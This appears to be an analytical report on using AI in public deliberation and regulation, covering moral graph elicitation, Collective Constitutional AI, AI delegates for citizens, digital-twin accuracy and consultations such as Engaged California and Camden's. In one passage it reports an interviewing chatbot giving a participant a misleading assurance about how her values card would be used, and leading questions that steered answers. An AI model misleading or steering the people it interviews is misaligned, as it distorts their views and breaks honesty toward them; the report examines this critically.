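The calculation assumes that wisdom carries over from one comparison to the next. Nobody in the example compared "safe access" with "short waits", yet "safe access" benefits from the judgement that "nobody stranded" is wiser than "short waits". The researchers think the assumption holds for at least one step but say it needs more study.

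### What the American study found

The 500 participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, and matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose the abortion question, one about a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median session took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants reached a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

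The most quoted figure is the 89% of participants who agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers asked them after the process, showing each participant their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise.

That is a good result, but participants judged only the position of one card, after seeing three cards out of 85. The paper's abstract says 89% thought the final graph was fair, and an appendix says people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own in 89% of cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* goes further and says 89% thought both the process and the output were fair. A participant could accept that her card's position was fair without holding any of these views.

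Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers are encouraging for a process in which nobody met, but they only measure how people felt immediately afterwards.

The researchers also ran two Polis discussions with 300 Americans each, one about rules for a chatbot and one about the abortion question. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Polis on every legitimacy question they compared. However, the researchers were testing a method they had invented, and part of the difference might come from the personal attention of an interview, which people may enjoy more than voting on a list.

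To test whether the graph brings out expertise, the researchers used software to find 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "informed autonomy". As links from more participants entered the graph, the card for this value rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This is what the method should do, but the result covers only one card, and 78% of the 60 interviews produced a different one.

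Another test examined whether values apply beyond the case that produced them. Participants looked through a mixture of value cards and picked those that would be wise in their chosen case. They picked cards from their own case 38.2% of the time and cards from other cases 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people approve of them anywhere, which would be a problem for a method meant to give specific guidance.

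### Voting on written principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler way to collect public input. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that developers use to train an AI system. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a modified version of Polis.

Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, mainly by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements under Polis's group-by-group formula until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, already used. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

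Researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well on language and maths tests. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public's principles specifically mentioned.

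*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", which slightly understates the agreement it required. The software found two opinion groups and multiplied their rates of agreement with each statement. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, so every statement that passed had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group. This kept either group from being outvoted by the other, but it did not protect people who disagreed with most of their own group.

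A more serious problem for a regulator is that Huang and colleagues did not ask the public how to settle conflicts between principles. They left that to the model and say that future work will need much more human input. Residents may overwhelmingly agree that buses should be quick and that everybody should be able to use them, but the regulator already knew that and still has to decide how much delay to accept so that people can pay in cash.

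Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the public's principles as vague, citing "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." A moral graph is meant to show which value comes first in a particular situation, but the researchers left a conflict unresolved about 4% of the time. Those conflicts might be the ones a regulator most needs to settle.

The constitution has the advantage of having been used to train a model, while Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later. But the tests did not directly measure whether the model obeyed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

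### Stewardship for one person

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she wants to live healthily. The assistant could treat this as a target and push her to improve her blood test results. Edelman and colleagues propose a value-stewardship agent, which would first ask what she means by health. It might find that she cares about having energy and enjoying physical activity. It would then record this in a form she could inspect and dispute.

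Value stewardship aims to prevent value collapse, in which people drift from the full range of things they care about towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. A woman who wants to be healthy so that she can dance might give up dancing and end up with excellent medical test results. Institutions can drift in a similar way. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of political pressure over test scores, which narrows the debate about schools until nobody mentions the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

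An agent that clarifies people's values could also change them. It might suggest "energy and enjoyment" so persuasively that the woman accepts it, even though she was worried about a disease that runs in her family. Edelman and colleagues list what separates real help from subtle manipulation as an open research question. When the agent works with one person, that person can at least say that the record is wrong.

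### Stewardship for a community

No single member can confirm a community's values. People disagree, move away and change their minds, and newcomers arrive who took no part in the deliberation.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest value data cooperatives. A neighbourhood organisation or professional body would work out its own norms over time and turn them into an add-on that adjusts a general AI model. Members who disagreed could leave or "fork" the project by copying it and developing their own version. This is meant to ensure that no group's values have to dominate everybody else's. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not say who could join or how members would settle disputes.

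The right to leave works well for software, because two groups can use two versions of a model, but it works badly for regulation. A resident who leaves a cooperative still breathes the air that the emission limit allows, and a kidney can go to only one patient. Forking could still be useful if each group sent its own record to the regulator. The regulator would still have to choose between two conflicting accounts, but it would see both instead of a compromise that neither group accepts.

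### What a public steward would have to do

If a regulator wanted to consult a record of public values more than once, a steward would have to maintain it. Some of the steward's duties come from the proposals above, while others are inferences from problems the proposals leave unsolved.

| Duty | Basis |
|---|---|
| Publish the record | Source: Klingefjord and colleagues want people to be able to explore and understand it |
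| Trace each value to its contributors | Source: Klingefjord and colleagues say that their graph allows this for every winning value |
| Hear challenges | Partly inference: Edelman and colleagues want values that people can contest, but in a personal assistant |
| Date entries | Partly inference: Laukkonen and colleagues describe numbered versions and comment periods for AI companies' rules |
| Renew consent | Inference |

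The following details are also inferences. Publishing the record and tracing its values can conflict with privacy. A reader should be able to check that a card about safe access came from real people, but Ruth's account of her sister could put the sister in danger if the husband recognised it. The steward could publish the card, the number of people who contributed to it and a short paraphrase, and let an independent auditor read the original interviews. Contributors could keep a private code for finding and correcting their own entries.

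The steward also has to trace each card back to what people originally said, because software that matches a new card to an existing one could merge two concerns that sound alike, as the phrase "passengers who rely on cash" did in the summary of bus comments. Klingefjord and colleagues match two cards only if they would lead someone to pay attention to exactly the same things, and they report that 95% of participants felt the shared card represented them well. The steward should hear from the other 5% before anyone uses the record.

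A contributor who says that a card misstates her view is the best authority on her view, so the steward should normally correct the card. Someone who says that a link between two values is wrong is disputing other people's judgement, so the steward could instead collect fresh judgements on that link and publish the old and new results.

Dating each entry helps the regulator work out what people knew when they spoke. For example, residents might have accepted card-only buses when every corner shop sold prepaid tickets. If the shops later stop selling them, the regulator can see from the date that the judgement rests on an old fact.

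Renewing consent means asking contributors, every few years or after a major change, whether they still hold the value and still want it on the record. Many won't reply. Keeping their entries but labelling them as unconfirmed seems better than deleting them or leaving them unmarked. Deleting them would gradually tilt the record towards people with time to answer letters, and leaving them unmarked could misrepresent people who have changed their minds.

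### Who decides what counts as a value

In the American study, the researchers chose the three cases, defined a value and wrote the instructions for the interviewer. A regulator would have the same power, and residents might reasonably ask why its definition should bind them.

Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain only the form of a value, much as grammar constrains the form of a sentence, and leave its content open. This is mostly right, since people on both sides of the abortion debate can write a card. But the form makes some content harder to express. Living kidney donors said the organ network had made them a promise. A card that lists "feelings of trust" as something officials should pay attention to captures only part of that claim, because a promise is an obligation, and the donors want the network to keep it whether or not breaking it would damage anyone's trust.

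A moral graph has only values cards. *Full-Stack Alignment* covers norms as well as values, so a fuller system could have a separate place for promises and rules.

Every process has somebody who decides what qualifies, even when participants can write free text. Huang and colleagues' moderators removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not give the model that ability. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define a good life. In the meantime, a steward could publish its definition of what qualifies in advance, and afterwards publish the contributions that failed to meet it.

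### Whether the interview removes political demands

Klingefjord and colleagues treat slogans mainly as a source of false conflict. They argue that people who shout opposing slogans often have compatible values, and that asking them about their personal choices reveals those values.

One of their published interviews shows what the process can leave out. A woman began by saying that abortion is murder, life is sacred and the baby has a soul. After several questions about her own life and faith, the software wrote her a card called "religious adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She liked this for Christians but objected to encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their beliefs. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she still said no. When it asked again, she agreed, "but only with fellow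 Christians", and the interview ended without a revised card.

Her main claim was about the baby, but the card does not mention the baby. The card would also apply to a girl whose religion permits abortion. The chatbot's assurance was misleading too, because the researchers were collecting cards for a shared graph they hoped would guide a model used by everybody.

The researchers present this interview as a success because it turned the most ideological answer about abortion into a personal value. They also found no relationship between how ideological a participant's first message was and how well the participant thought their values expressed what they cared about. This is evidence against the suspicion that committed people feel cheated. It doesn't show that the cards preserved people's demands, because someone can agree that a card expresses something she cares about even if it omits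 what she came to say.

*Full-Stack Alignment* accepts that a slogan like "Abolish the Police" can be shorthand for a detailed position on public spending and community safety. An interview might keep the concern for safety but lose the position on spending, which is the part a government could act on. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the original demand next to the values card. It would then know what the person wants it to do and could use the card to understand why.

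Klingefjord and colleagues also admit that some disputes are about power, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their method cannot resolve these disputes, and they suggest using separate models for the two sides or holding a vote. The dispute between younger and older patients over kidneys is partly about power.

### Whether the interviewer steers the answers

The interviewer asks the questions, decides when it has enough information and writes the card. In the same published interview, it asked the woman whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and closer to her values, a question most people would answer yes to. She said yes, and the interviewer then wrote the card.

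Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of free-text systems, pointing out that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what users wanted from model suggestions they merely accepted. Their preferred method also has this weakness.

The stories about wisdom may be more open to bias than the interviews. For the parenting case, GPT-4 wrote about someone who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. The character explains that discipline was really meant to serve achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity serves them better. Participants agreed that the character had become wiser. But a parent who values discipline because it teaches children to consider other people would reject this explanation, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone shares her view.

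Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say they need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real changes of mind from participants' interviews. They could also point out that participants can edit their cards and answer "no" or "not sure" to any story.

A regulator could measure the bias by having two different models, or a model and a trained person, interview the same residents, and then comparing the cards. It could also show half the residents a story in which a character moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally good story in which the character moves the other way. If both halves say the character became wiser, the judgement depends more on the storyteller than on the values.

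### Whether "wiser" hides a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting on values because it would favour what is already popular. They want to capture the "forward edge" of people's moral learning instead. But a link enters their graph when a majority of the people who judged it agree, so the graph is still built from many small votes.

Those votes can involve very few people. If each of the 500 participants judged three stories, that makes 1,500 judgements for 100 links, or an average of at most 15 per link. In the bus example, suppose 15 residents judged the story about "safe access" and approved it by eight votes to seven. If one of the eight had voted the other way, the link would disappear, and "safe access" would fall from first place to joint last.

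The defenders' best reply is that what participants are asked matters more than how their answers are counted. Participants read an argument and judge whether somebody learned something, rather than saying which value they prefer, so they can recognise a value they would never have suggested. The researchers add that participants mostly agreed on the direction of the links and that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. If people had been voting for their own side, they would probably have produced more contradictions.

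GPT-4 may account for some of that consistency, since it grouped the values and wrote the stories that connected them. If those stories tended to show people becoming more tolerant and less strict, participants could produce a consistent graph by finding each story plausible.

Calling one value wiser than another can also do harm. An older kidney patient who loses a vote knows that more people took the other side, and she can try to persuade them next time. If the regulator records her value as less wise, it implies that she has something to learn. A regulator could report the same information more neutrally by publishing the story, the number of people who judged it and how they voted. It could then treat a link that passed by eight to seven as an open disagreement.

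## AI delegates that speak for citizens

A steward's record shows officials what people have said they value, but an AI delegate may have to answer a question that the person it represents has never been asked.

### The argument from speed

Edelman and colleagues expect companies' AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond. In their example, a powerful company's AI system secures the permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. A poll would come too late, but they suggest that AI representatives with structured models of what residents value might negotiate limits on the project in real time. They also warn that countries that rely on human decision-making may miss many of the advantages of AI and struggle to compete.

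The permit example supports the argument less than it seems to, because a permit takes effect only when the regulator grants it. However fast the application arrives, the regulator can wait until it has heard from residents. The argument is stronger where a company needs no permission, as when trading software causes damage within minutes, or where AI systems file more applications than any public could consider. Competition adds to the disadvantages of waiting, but the regulator can weigh these like any others.

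Some reasons for using delegates don't depend on speed. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegates could let people contribute to more discussions than they have time for, and to technical debates that would otherwise require training. Delegates could also consider confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public, although the people they represent would then find it hard to check how the delegates used it.

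### How a delegate works

A developer starts with something the person has said or chosen, such as survey answers, past votes or an interview. The developer either puts this material in a language model's prompt or trains the model further on it (fine-tuning). The model then predicts the person's position on new questions. Some delegates only vote, while others also write arguments and bargain.

The developer can test a delegate by comparing its predictions with real answers it wasn't given, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4o's predicted ratings. The score means little unless it is compared with how often people repeat their own answer when asked again, and with how well a model predicts answers without any information about the person.

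Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different test. They argue that a delegate doesn't have to copy a person's words, as long as it leads to an equally good result. Write π* for what the group's members would really do and π̃ for what happens when delegates replace some or all of them. The delegates' error is then

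max over τ and Q of the difference between E[Q(result under π*, τ)] and E[Q(result under π̃, τ)]

τ is a procedure for turning contributions into a result, Q is each person's benefit from that result, and E is the average over chance. Taking the maximum requires delegates to do well under every procedure and set of benefits considered.

This test could miss the loss of a rare objection. If the procedure ignores unusual comments, the result will be the same whether or not the delegate includes Ruth's point about her sister. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the AI mediator in their experiment tended to disregard outlying critiques.

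### Replacing the critique

That experiment used data from the Habermas Machine project, covering 2,290 people in the UK and 1,662 rounds of discussion in groups of three to five. The researchers fine-tuned two models to predict each person's written critique of the group's draft statement. They gave the models the person's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. They tested the models on 462 people whose data was not used in training.

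When critiques from the fine-tuned models replaced one or all of the real critiques, the revised statements scored about as well. Critiques from models without the fine-tuning led to significantly worse statements. A person's earlier writing helped the models much more than demographic details did.

Jarrett and colleagues set their delegates a fairly easy task, because each person had already given an opinion on the question. In one example, a participant's critique repeated an earlier worry that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, and the larger model's critique raised the same worry. Other models supplied all the scores, and no participant said whether a delegate had represented them well. The researchers say they built the delegates for simulations that could help people design better procedures, not to replace human accountability.

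### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that reprints a 2024 study with Grandi and Hidalgo, describes a harder test. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half.

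The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and three of the others scored about 70%. The models usually did better than assuming that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate who shares their political orientation. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy.

But the models received only details such as a person's politics, age, sex, education and location, so two left-wing 26-year-old men with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would get identical delegates. All six models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one.

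The models were much more useful for estimating the whole group's views. Real choices from 5% of the volunteers (about 13 people) explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding one model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. Gudiño-Rosero still concludes that language models are not ready for full-scale use as delegates. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

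### Delegates in public use

*Habermolt* reports on a public website where AI delegates hold discussions for their users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information for. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement from the rankings. The user may not know that the discussion took place.

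By May 2026, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions from memory and 0.649 for opinions after an interview, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that the language model's own views fill gaps in the delegate's information about the user.

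A regulator might also find the website's results hard to use. The researchers had two AI judges rate ten ways of producing a group statement. The website's own method represented the delegates best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When the researchers asked one model to write something specific, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge thought this statement represented the delegates much less well, while the other saw only a small difference.

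### What "85% accurate" means

Many researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. An early study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported an accuracy of 85%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, the relative accuracy is 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an absolute accuracy of 0.72 and a relative accuracy of 0.88 for another set of twins. It also points out that every twin leaves something out, because no set of answers captures a whole person.

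Peng and colleagues invited the people that second set of twins was modeled on to take part in 19 new studies, then asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
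| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, which is why random answers score so well. Most of the twins' accuracy came from matching how people in general tend to answer. The correlations show that the 500 answers helped a little in telling people apart, but a correlation of about 0.2 is low for a system that might vote on somebody's behalf. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error because they stayed close to the population average, although GPT-4 was a partial exception.

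### When errors change the result

Suppose a regulator uses AI delegates to consult 1,000 residents about an infrastructure permit, and the delegates correctly report the positions of 850 of them. In reality, 540 residents oppose the permit and 460 support it. The opponents include all 200 people whose homes are on the route.

If the delegates are 85% accurate overall and their errors are random, each has an 85% chance of being right. But if the errors are concentrated among residents on the route, the same overall accuracy could mean that delegates are right about only 45% of those residents and 95% of the others.

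| Residents | Really oppose | Predicted to oppose, random errors | Predicted to oppose, concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on the route | 200 | 170 | 90 |
| 800 others | 340 | 358 | 346 |
| Total | 540 | 528 | 436 |

Random errors shrink the majority but rarely reverse it, because mistakes about opponents and supporters largely cancel out. In this example, the chance of losing the majority to random errors is below 1%, but concentrated errors turn a 54% majority against the permit into a 56% majority for it.

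Concentrated errors have this effect only if the people in the group mostly share a view. If the people on the route were evenly divided, the errors about them would cancel out too. The result changes when the net number of people moved to the losing side is more than half the winning margin. The margin here is 80, so a net shift of 41 people is enough. If all 150 mistakes went the same way, they could overturn a majority of almost 65%.

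A rule that let residents on the route block the permit wouldn't protect them either, because according to their delegates, 110 of the 200 support the permit.

Errors may be concentrated in certain groups, since the models in the Brazilian study were consistently worse at predicting some groups' views. A new project could also create a minority that the model cannot recognise. Someone whose house is on the project's route may have the same age, income and politics as someone across town, and a delegate that relies on those details will assign them the same opinion.

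### Old answers to new questions

Edelman and colleagues object to delegates that extrapolate from past preferences, because such delegates treat preferences as fixed. For example, a woman who lives on the route of a proposed railway might have told an interviewer two years ago that the government should approve railways faster. Her delegate would report her general view of railways correctly but get her view of this railway wrong.

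Edelman and colleagues would rather have AI delegates extrapolate from a record of people's values, such as a moral graph. If the record shows that a citizen wants faster railways so that people can reach work, it at least leaves room for her to object when building one would mean losing her home. But Edelman and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such records can reliably guide an AI system in ways people would endorse.

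When a user corrects a delegate's opinion in Habermolt, the software can't distinguish a mistake by the delegate from a change in the user's view. The correction usually updates the delegate's memory, but not the opinions it has already given in similar discussions. The more active the delegate has been, the more of these opinions the user has to find and fix.

### What people miss when a delegate takes part

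Deliberation is supposed to give people a chance to change their minds, and they could lose that chance if a delegate speaks for them. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 746 Americans, who divided budgets among priorities for AI safety. Each person joined one discussion directly, alongside four AI agents, and had a delegate speak for them in another. People changed their own allocation by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after a delegate took part for them.

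The small gap suggests that people with delegates can still learn. But the experiment had no group that simply answered twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The participants also had an interview beforehand and rated the process as it ran. Someone whose delegate acts without telling them gets neither of these prompts to think again.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they did, and at 6.9 when a delegate represented them. One participant said of the delegate, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants gave 6.1 to a process in which a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

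Delegates may also agree too easily. In 1,000 discussions with simulated people, the agents settled on a written policy at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to force some conflict. In almost 6,000 simulated budget discussions, delegates had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and their influence also depended on which language model they used. Two residents with the same opinion could therefore have unequal influence because of settings neither understood.

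### Who answers for a mistake

Voters can demand an explanation from an elected representative who misjudges them, and can choose somebody else. Residents can't vote out an AI delegate. If it misjudges them, the company that trained the model can blame the regulator for relying on it, and the regulator can blame residents for not correcting their delegates. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this lack of accountability, and ask how such systems could stay legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee.

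None of these studies reports a regulator using AI delegates. The closest official example Anthis and colleagues mention is Deliberation.io, which Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed in 2025, but they describe it as a way to facilitate public discussion rather than represent the public. The safeguards below therefore have no track record in regulation, and the permit example is a useful way to test them.

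### Testing the safeguards

Edelman and colleagues want AI representatives to give auditable reasons based on the values of the people affected. If a delegate spoke for a woman living on a proposed railway route, its reason might be "supports faster approval of railways", with a link to her interview. An auditor would find the quotation genuine and see no problem, because only she could say that her support doesn't extend to her own street. The reasons would be more useful after she complained, because they would show which earlier statement caused the mistake.

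Recall would let a resident correct or withdraw her delegate's position, but people seldom use this kind of option. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by Habermolt, only eight had ever revised one, even though the website sends weekly emails with an action to review. A regulator could do better by telling residents what their delegates will submit and waiting for replies before counting any submissions. This would take weeks, a short delay compared with the years it takes to build a railway.

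Asking a sample of real people is a stronger check, if the regulator samples the right ones. A random sample of 100 residents would include only about 20 from the route, and the delegates' overall accuracy would look reassuring at 85%. A sample of 100 people from the route would show about 45% accuracy, give or take ten points.

But once the regulator has reached those people, it may not need the delegates. Peng and colleagues roughly calculated that an estimate of the average answer from their whole set of twins was about as accurate as one from a sample of ten people. The Brazilian results suggest using a model to extend a small sample of real answers rather than to replace the public.

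With human ratification, the delegates' decision would remain a proposal until residents, a mini-public or an official approved it. The public could then hold the approvers to account, but people shown a finished answer may accept it too readily, as officials may have done with CAT's proposed themes. The people ratifying a decision should therefore write down their own view before they see the delegates' result.

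A provisional decision would lapse after, say, 60 days unless people confirmed it. This suits measures that a regulator can easily undo, such as a temporary halt to trading. It does little to protect people from irreversible harm, such as the demolition of their house, that happens before the decision lapses.

For permits, it would be safer to let delegates delay a project but not approve one. Even with the concentrated errors, 436 of the 1,000 delegates objected, so a rule that paused any project when a fifth of them objected would have paused this one. The rule would also cause false alarms. With random errors at the same accuracy, it would usually pause a project that only 8% of residents really opposed, and the regulator would have to ask real people before letting it go ahead.

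## Building deliberation into a regulatory body

Before using any of these methods, a regulator must decide who sets the question, who takes part, who runs the AI system, what form the result takes and how far the regulator must follow it. To see how these choices interact, suppose the transport regulator considering an end to cash on buses can legally make the rule and decides to consult the public with the help of AI.

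### Who sets the question

The regulator might do better to ask "How should people be able to pay on buses, and how much extra waiting is that worth?" than "Should buses stop taking cash?" People would mostly answer the second question yes or no, and the idea of selling prepaid cards for cash in local shops would come up only if somebody went beyond the question. The regulator also has to say what it can't change. If the law lets it decide how passengers pay but not how much, people should know before they start developing proposals that it can't introduce free travel cards.

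The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, chose the questions for its Citizens Council itself. It set up the Council in 2002, according to NICE's *25 years of helping to get the best care to people fast*. The members broadly represented UK adults and met in the style of a citizens' jury, without any AI. The questions in NICE's list of the Council's reports are mostly general, such as which values matter when fairness conflicts with efficiency. An answer to such a question can guide many decisions, but a committee still has to work out what it implies for a particular drug.

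An organisation that sets the question can also avoid the subjects it finds awkward. According to demnext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, who promotes citizens' assemblies, said that AI companies often leave out key questions when they consult the public on their own products. She asked whether such exercises are oversight or a search for legitimacy. The same question applies to a regulator that consults on its own rule.

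An open text box gives participants some power to change the subject. In May 2026 California opened a statewide consultation through Engaged California, its digital democracy programme. The Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes questions about AI at work, its effect on the economy and what the government should do. The strongest support in the resulting report, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), was for making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, none of which is mainly about jobs.

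The bus regulator could go further and let a dozen passengers and drivers rewrite its question before the consultation opens. If it published both versions, everyone could see what the group had changed.

### Who takes part

An open invitation is a good way to find unexpected objections, while a random draw gives a better idea of what the wider public would think of them. The London Borough of Camden combined the two in "Who Cares?", a consultation on adult social care that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Camden was the first local authority to try this model, called Waves, which the think tank Demos leads.

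Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a process that began with more than 1,200 residents answering a single question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Demos then selected 41 of them at random, in a way that reflected the borough's population, for three online sessions. The wider public commented on the group's ideas, and the group met again to reach its conclusions.

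This design lets each group do what it is good at, but the 41 came from people who had already chosen to answer. Matching them to the population by age or ethnicity does not make their interest in social care typical. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry recruited more widely for an online assembly on scam advertising. It texted random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who volunteered. They were self-selected too, but the ministry had at least invited many people who would never have visited a consultation website.

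A small random group can also miss the people a rule would hurt most. If 8% of passengers share Ruth's worry about women hiding from violent husbands, a random group of 40 has a 4% chance of including no one who does. If 1% share it, the chance is 67%. The regulator could reserve seats for people with the most at stake, but a woman in hiding may not want to explain why she qualifies for one. A domestic-violence charity could argue her case, and the randomly chosen members could decide how much weight to give it.

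Engaged California's first project invited more than 3,000 residents affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 to set priorities for recovery. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports 3,977 votes on 19 policy options, or only about 209 per option. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) thought the project had done reasonably well on diversity given the time available, but still needed a more representative mix of participants. He recommended paying participants and providing childcare, but noted that rules on public money had limited the state's ability to pay people directly. Weinberg is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, which is a partner in the programme, so he is a sympathetic critic.

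### Who runs the AI system

The regulator can have its own staff run the software, as British departments do with Consult, or hire a company or university to do it. This choice matters more when the software does more of the interpretation. In Los Angeles, specialists and community leaders used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into the 19 options. Participants could then vote only on those options, although they could still discuss them online.

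Government Technology reports that staff at California's Office of Data and Innovation also use a dashboard to look for policy ideas in comments that make no explicit proposal. This could help Ruth, who described her sister's situation without suggesting a rule, but it could also produce a proposal she never intended. The office has made its raw data available for independent analysis, so a sceptic can repeat the sorting and check for other options. If the bus regulator did the same, it would need to withhold comments like Ruth's that could identify somebody at risk.

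Software can also run the discussion. In Camden, a trained human facilitated part of each conversation, while in other parts the participants mostly managed themselves and the software prompted anyone who had been quiet. Depending on the session, 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to contribute in the self-managed parts. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant said that two others had hardly spoken because they seemed nervous. Several people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. The Demos facilitator who wrote the account concluded that it was still unclear whether software could replace human facilitators.

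For the bus rule, it would make sense for the regulator's staff to run the tool that sorts comments and for an outside university to run the panel. The staff know the policy and have to answer for the result, while the university has less to gain from a panel that agrees with the draft. An independent reviewer would need to see the original comments and the instructions given to the software. Outside companies create further risks, because a supplier may control the settings as well as the software.

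### What form the result takes

The Los Angeles action plan contains the five most popular options, including burying power lines (92% average support) and improving water systems for firefighting (87%). The plan reports support for each option separately, so it does not show how much residents would pay for buried lines or whether they would accept slower rebuilding to get them.

Supporters and sympathetic critics disagree about how much this project achieved. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) claims that survivors "made trade-offs" and produced something close to a governing document. Weinberg thinks a brief exchange of text can reveal priorities but generally can't resolve complex trade-offs. The published results fit his view better, though a short text-based process was a reasonable choice for people who had just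 lost their homes.

A result is more useful when participants state which value comes first. NICE has since replaced the Citizens Council with NICE Listens. One heading in the programme's report on NICE's priorities calls for addressing environmental sustainability as long as this does not harm people's care. A committee comparing two treatments can apply that condition, whereas an instruction to "consider sustainability" would barely limit its choice.

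A 40-member panel on bus fares might conclude that buses can stop taking cash once at least three shops in every district sell anonymous prepaid cards for cash, with 31 members in favor and nine wanting cash kept on every route. A good report from the panel would give the vote, both sides' reasons, and the facts the majority relied on.

### How much force it has

In the weakest arrangement, the panel only advises, and the regulator reads its report and is free to act on it or not. *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), by iDSI, a network that advises countries on health spending, explains that NICE's board assessed each of the Council's reports and decided how to use the findings.

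Under a comply-or-explain duty, the regulator would have to adopt the panel's condition about shops or publish its reasons for refusing. The duty works only if the recommendation is specific. If the panel had asked for "accessible payment for everybody", the regulator could avoid giving reasons by saying that almost any rule complied.

California's current arrangement is somewhere between the two. Under an executive order of 21 May 2026, state agencies "shall incorporate, to the extent practicable" the findings of the AI consultation (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). That is stronger than ordinary advice, but the clause does not require an agency to explain why it found something impracticable. The California Governor's Office (2026) described the effect more cautiously, saying the results would "help inform" work under the order.

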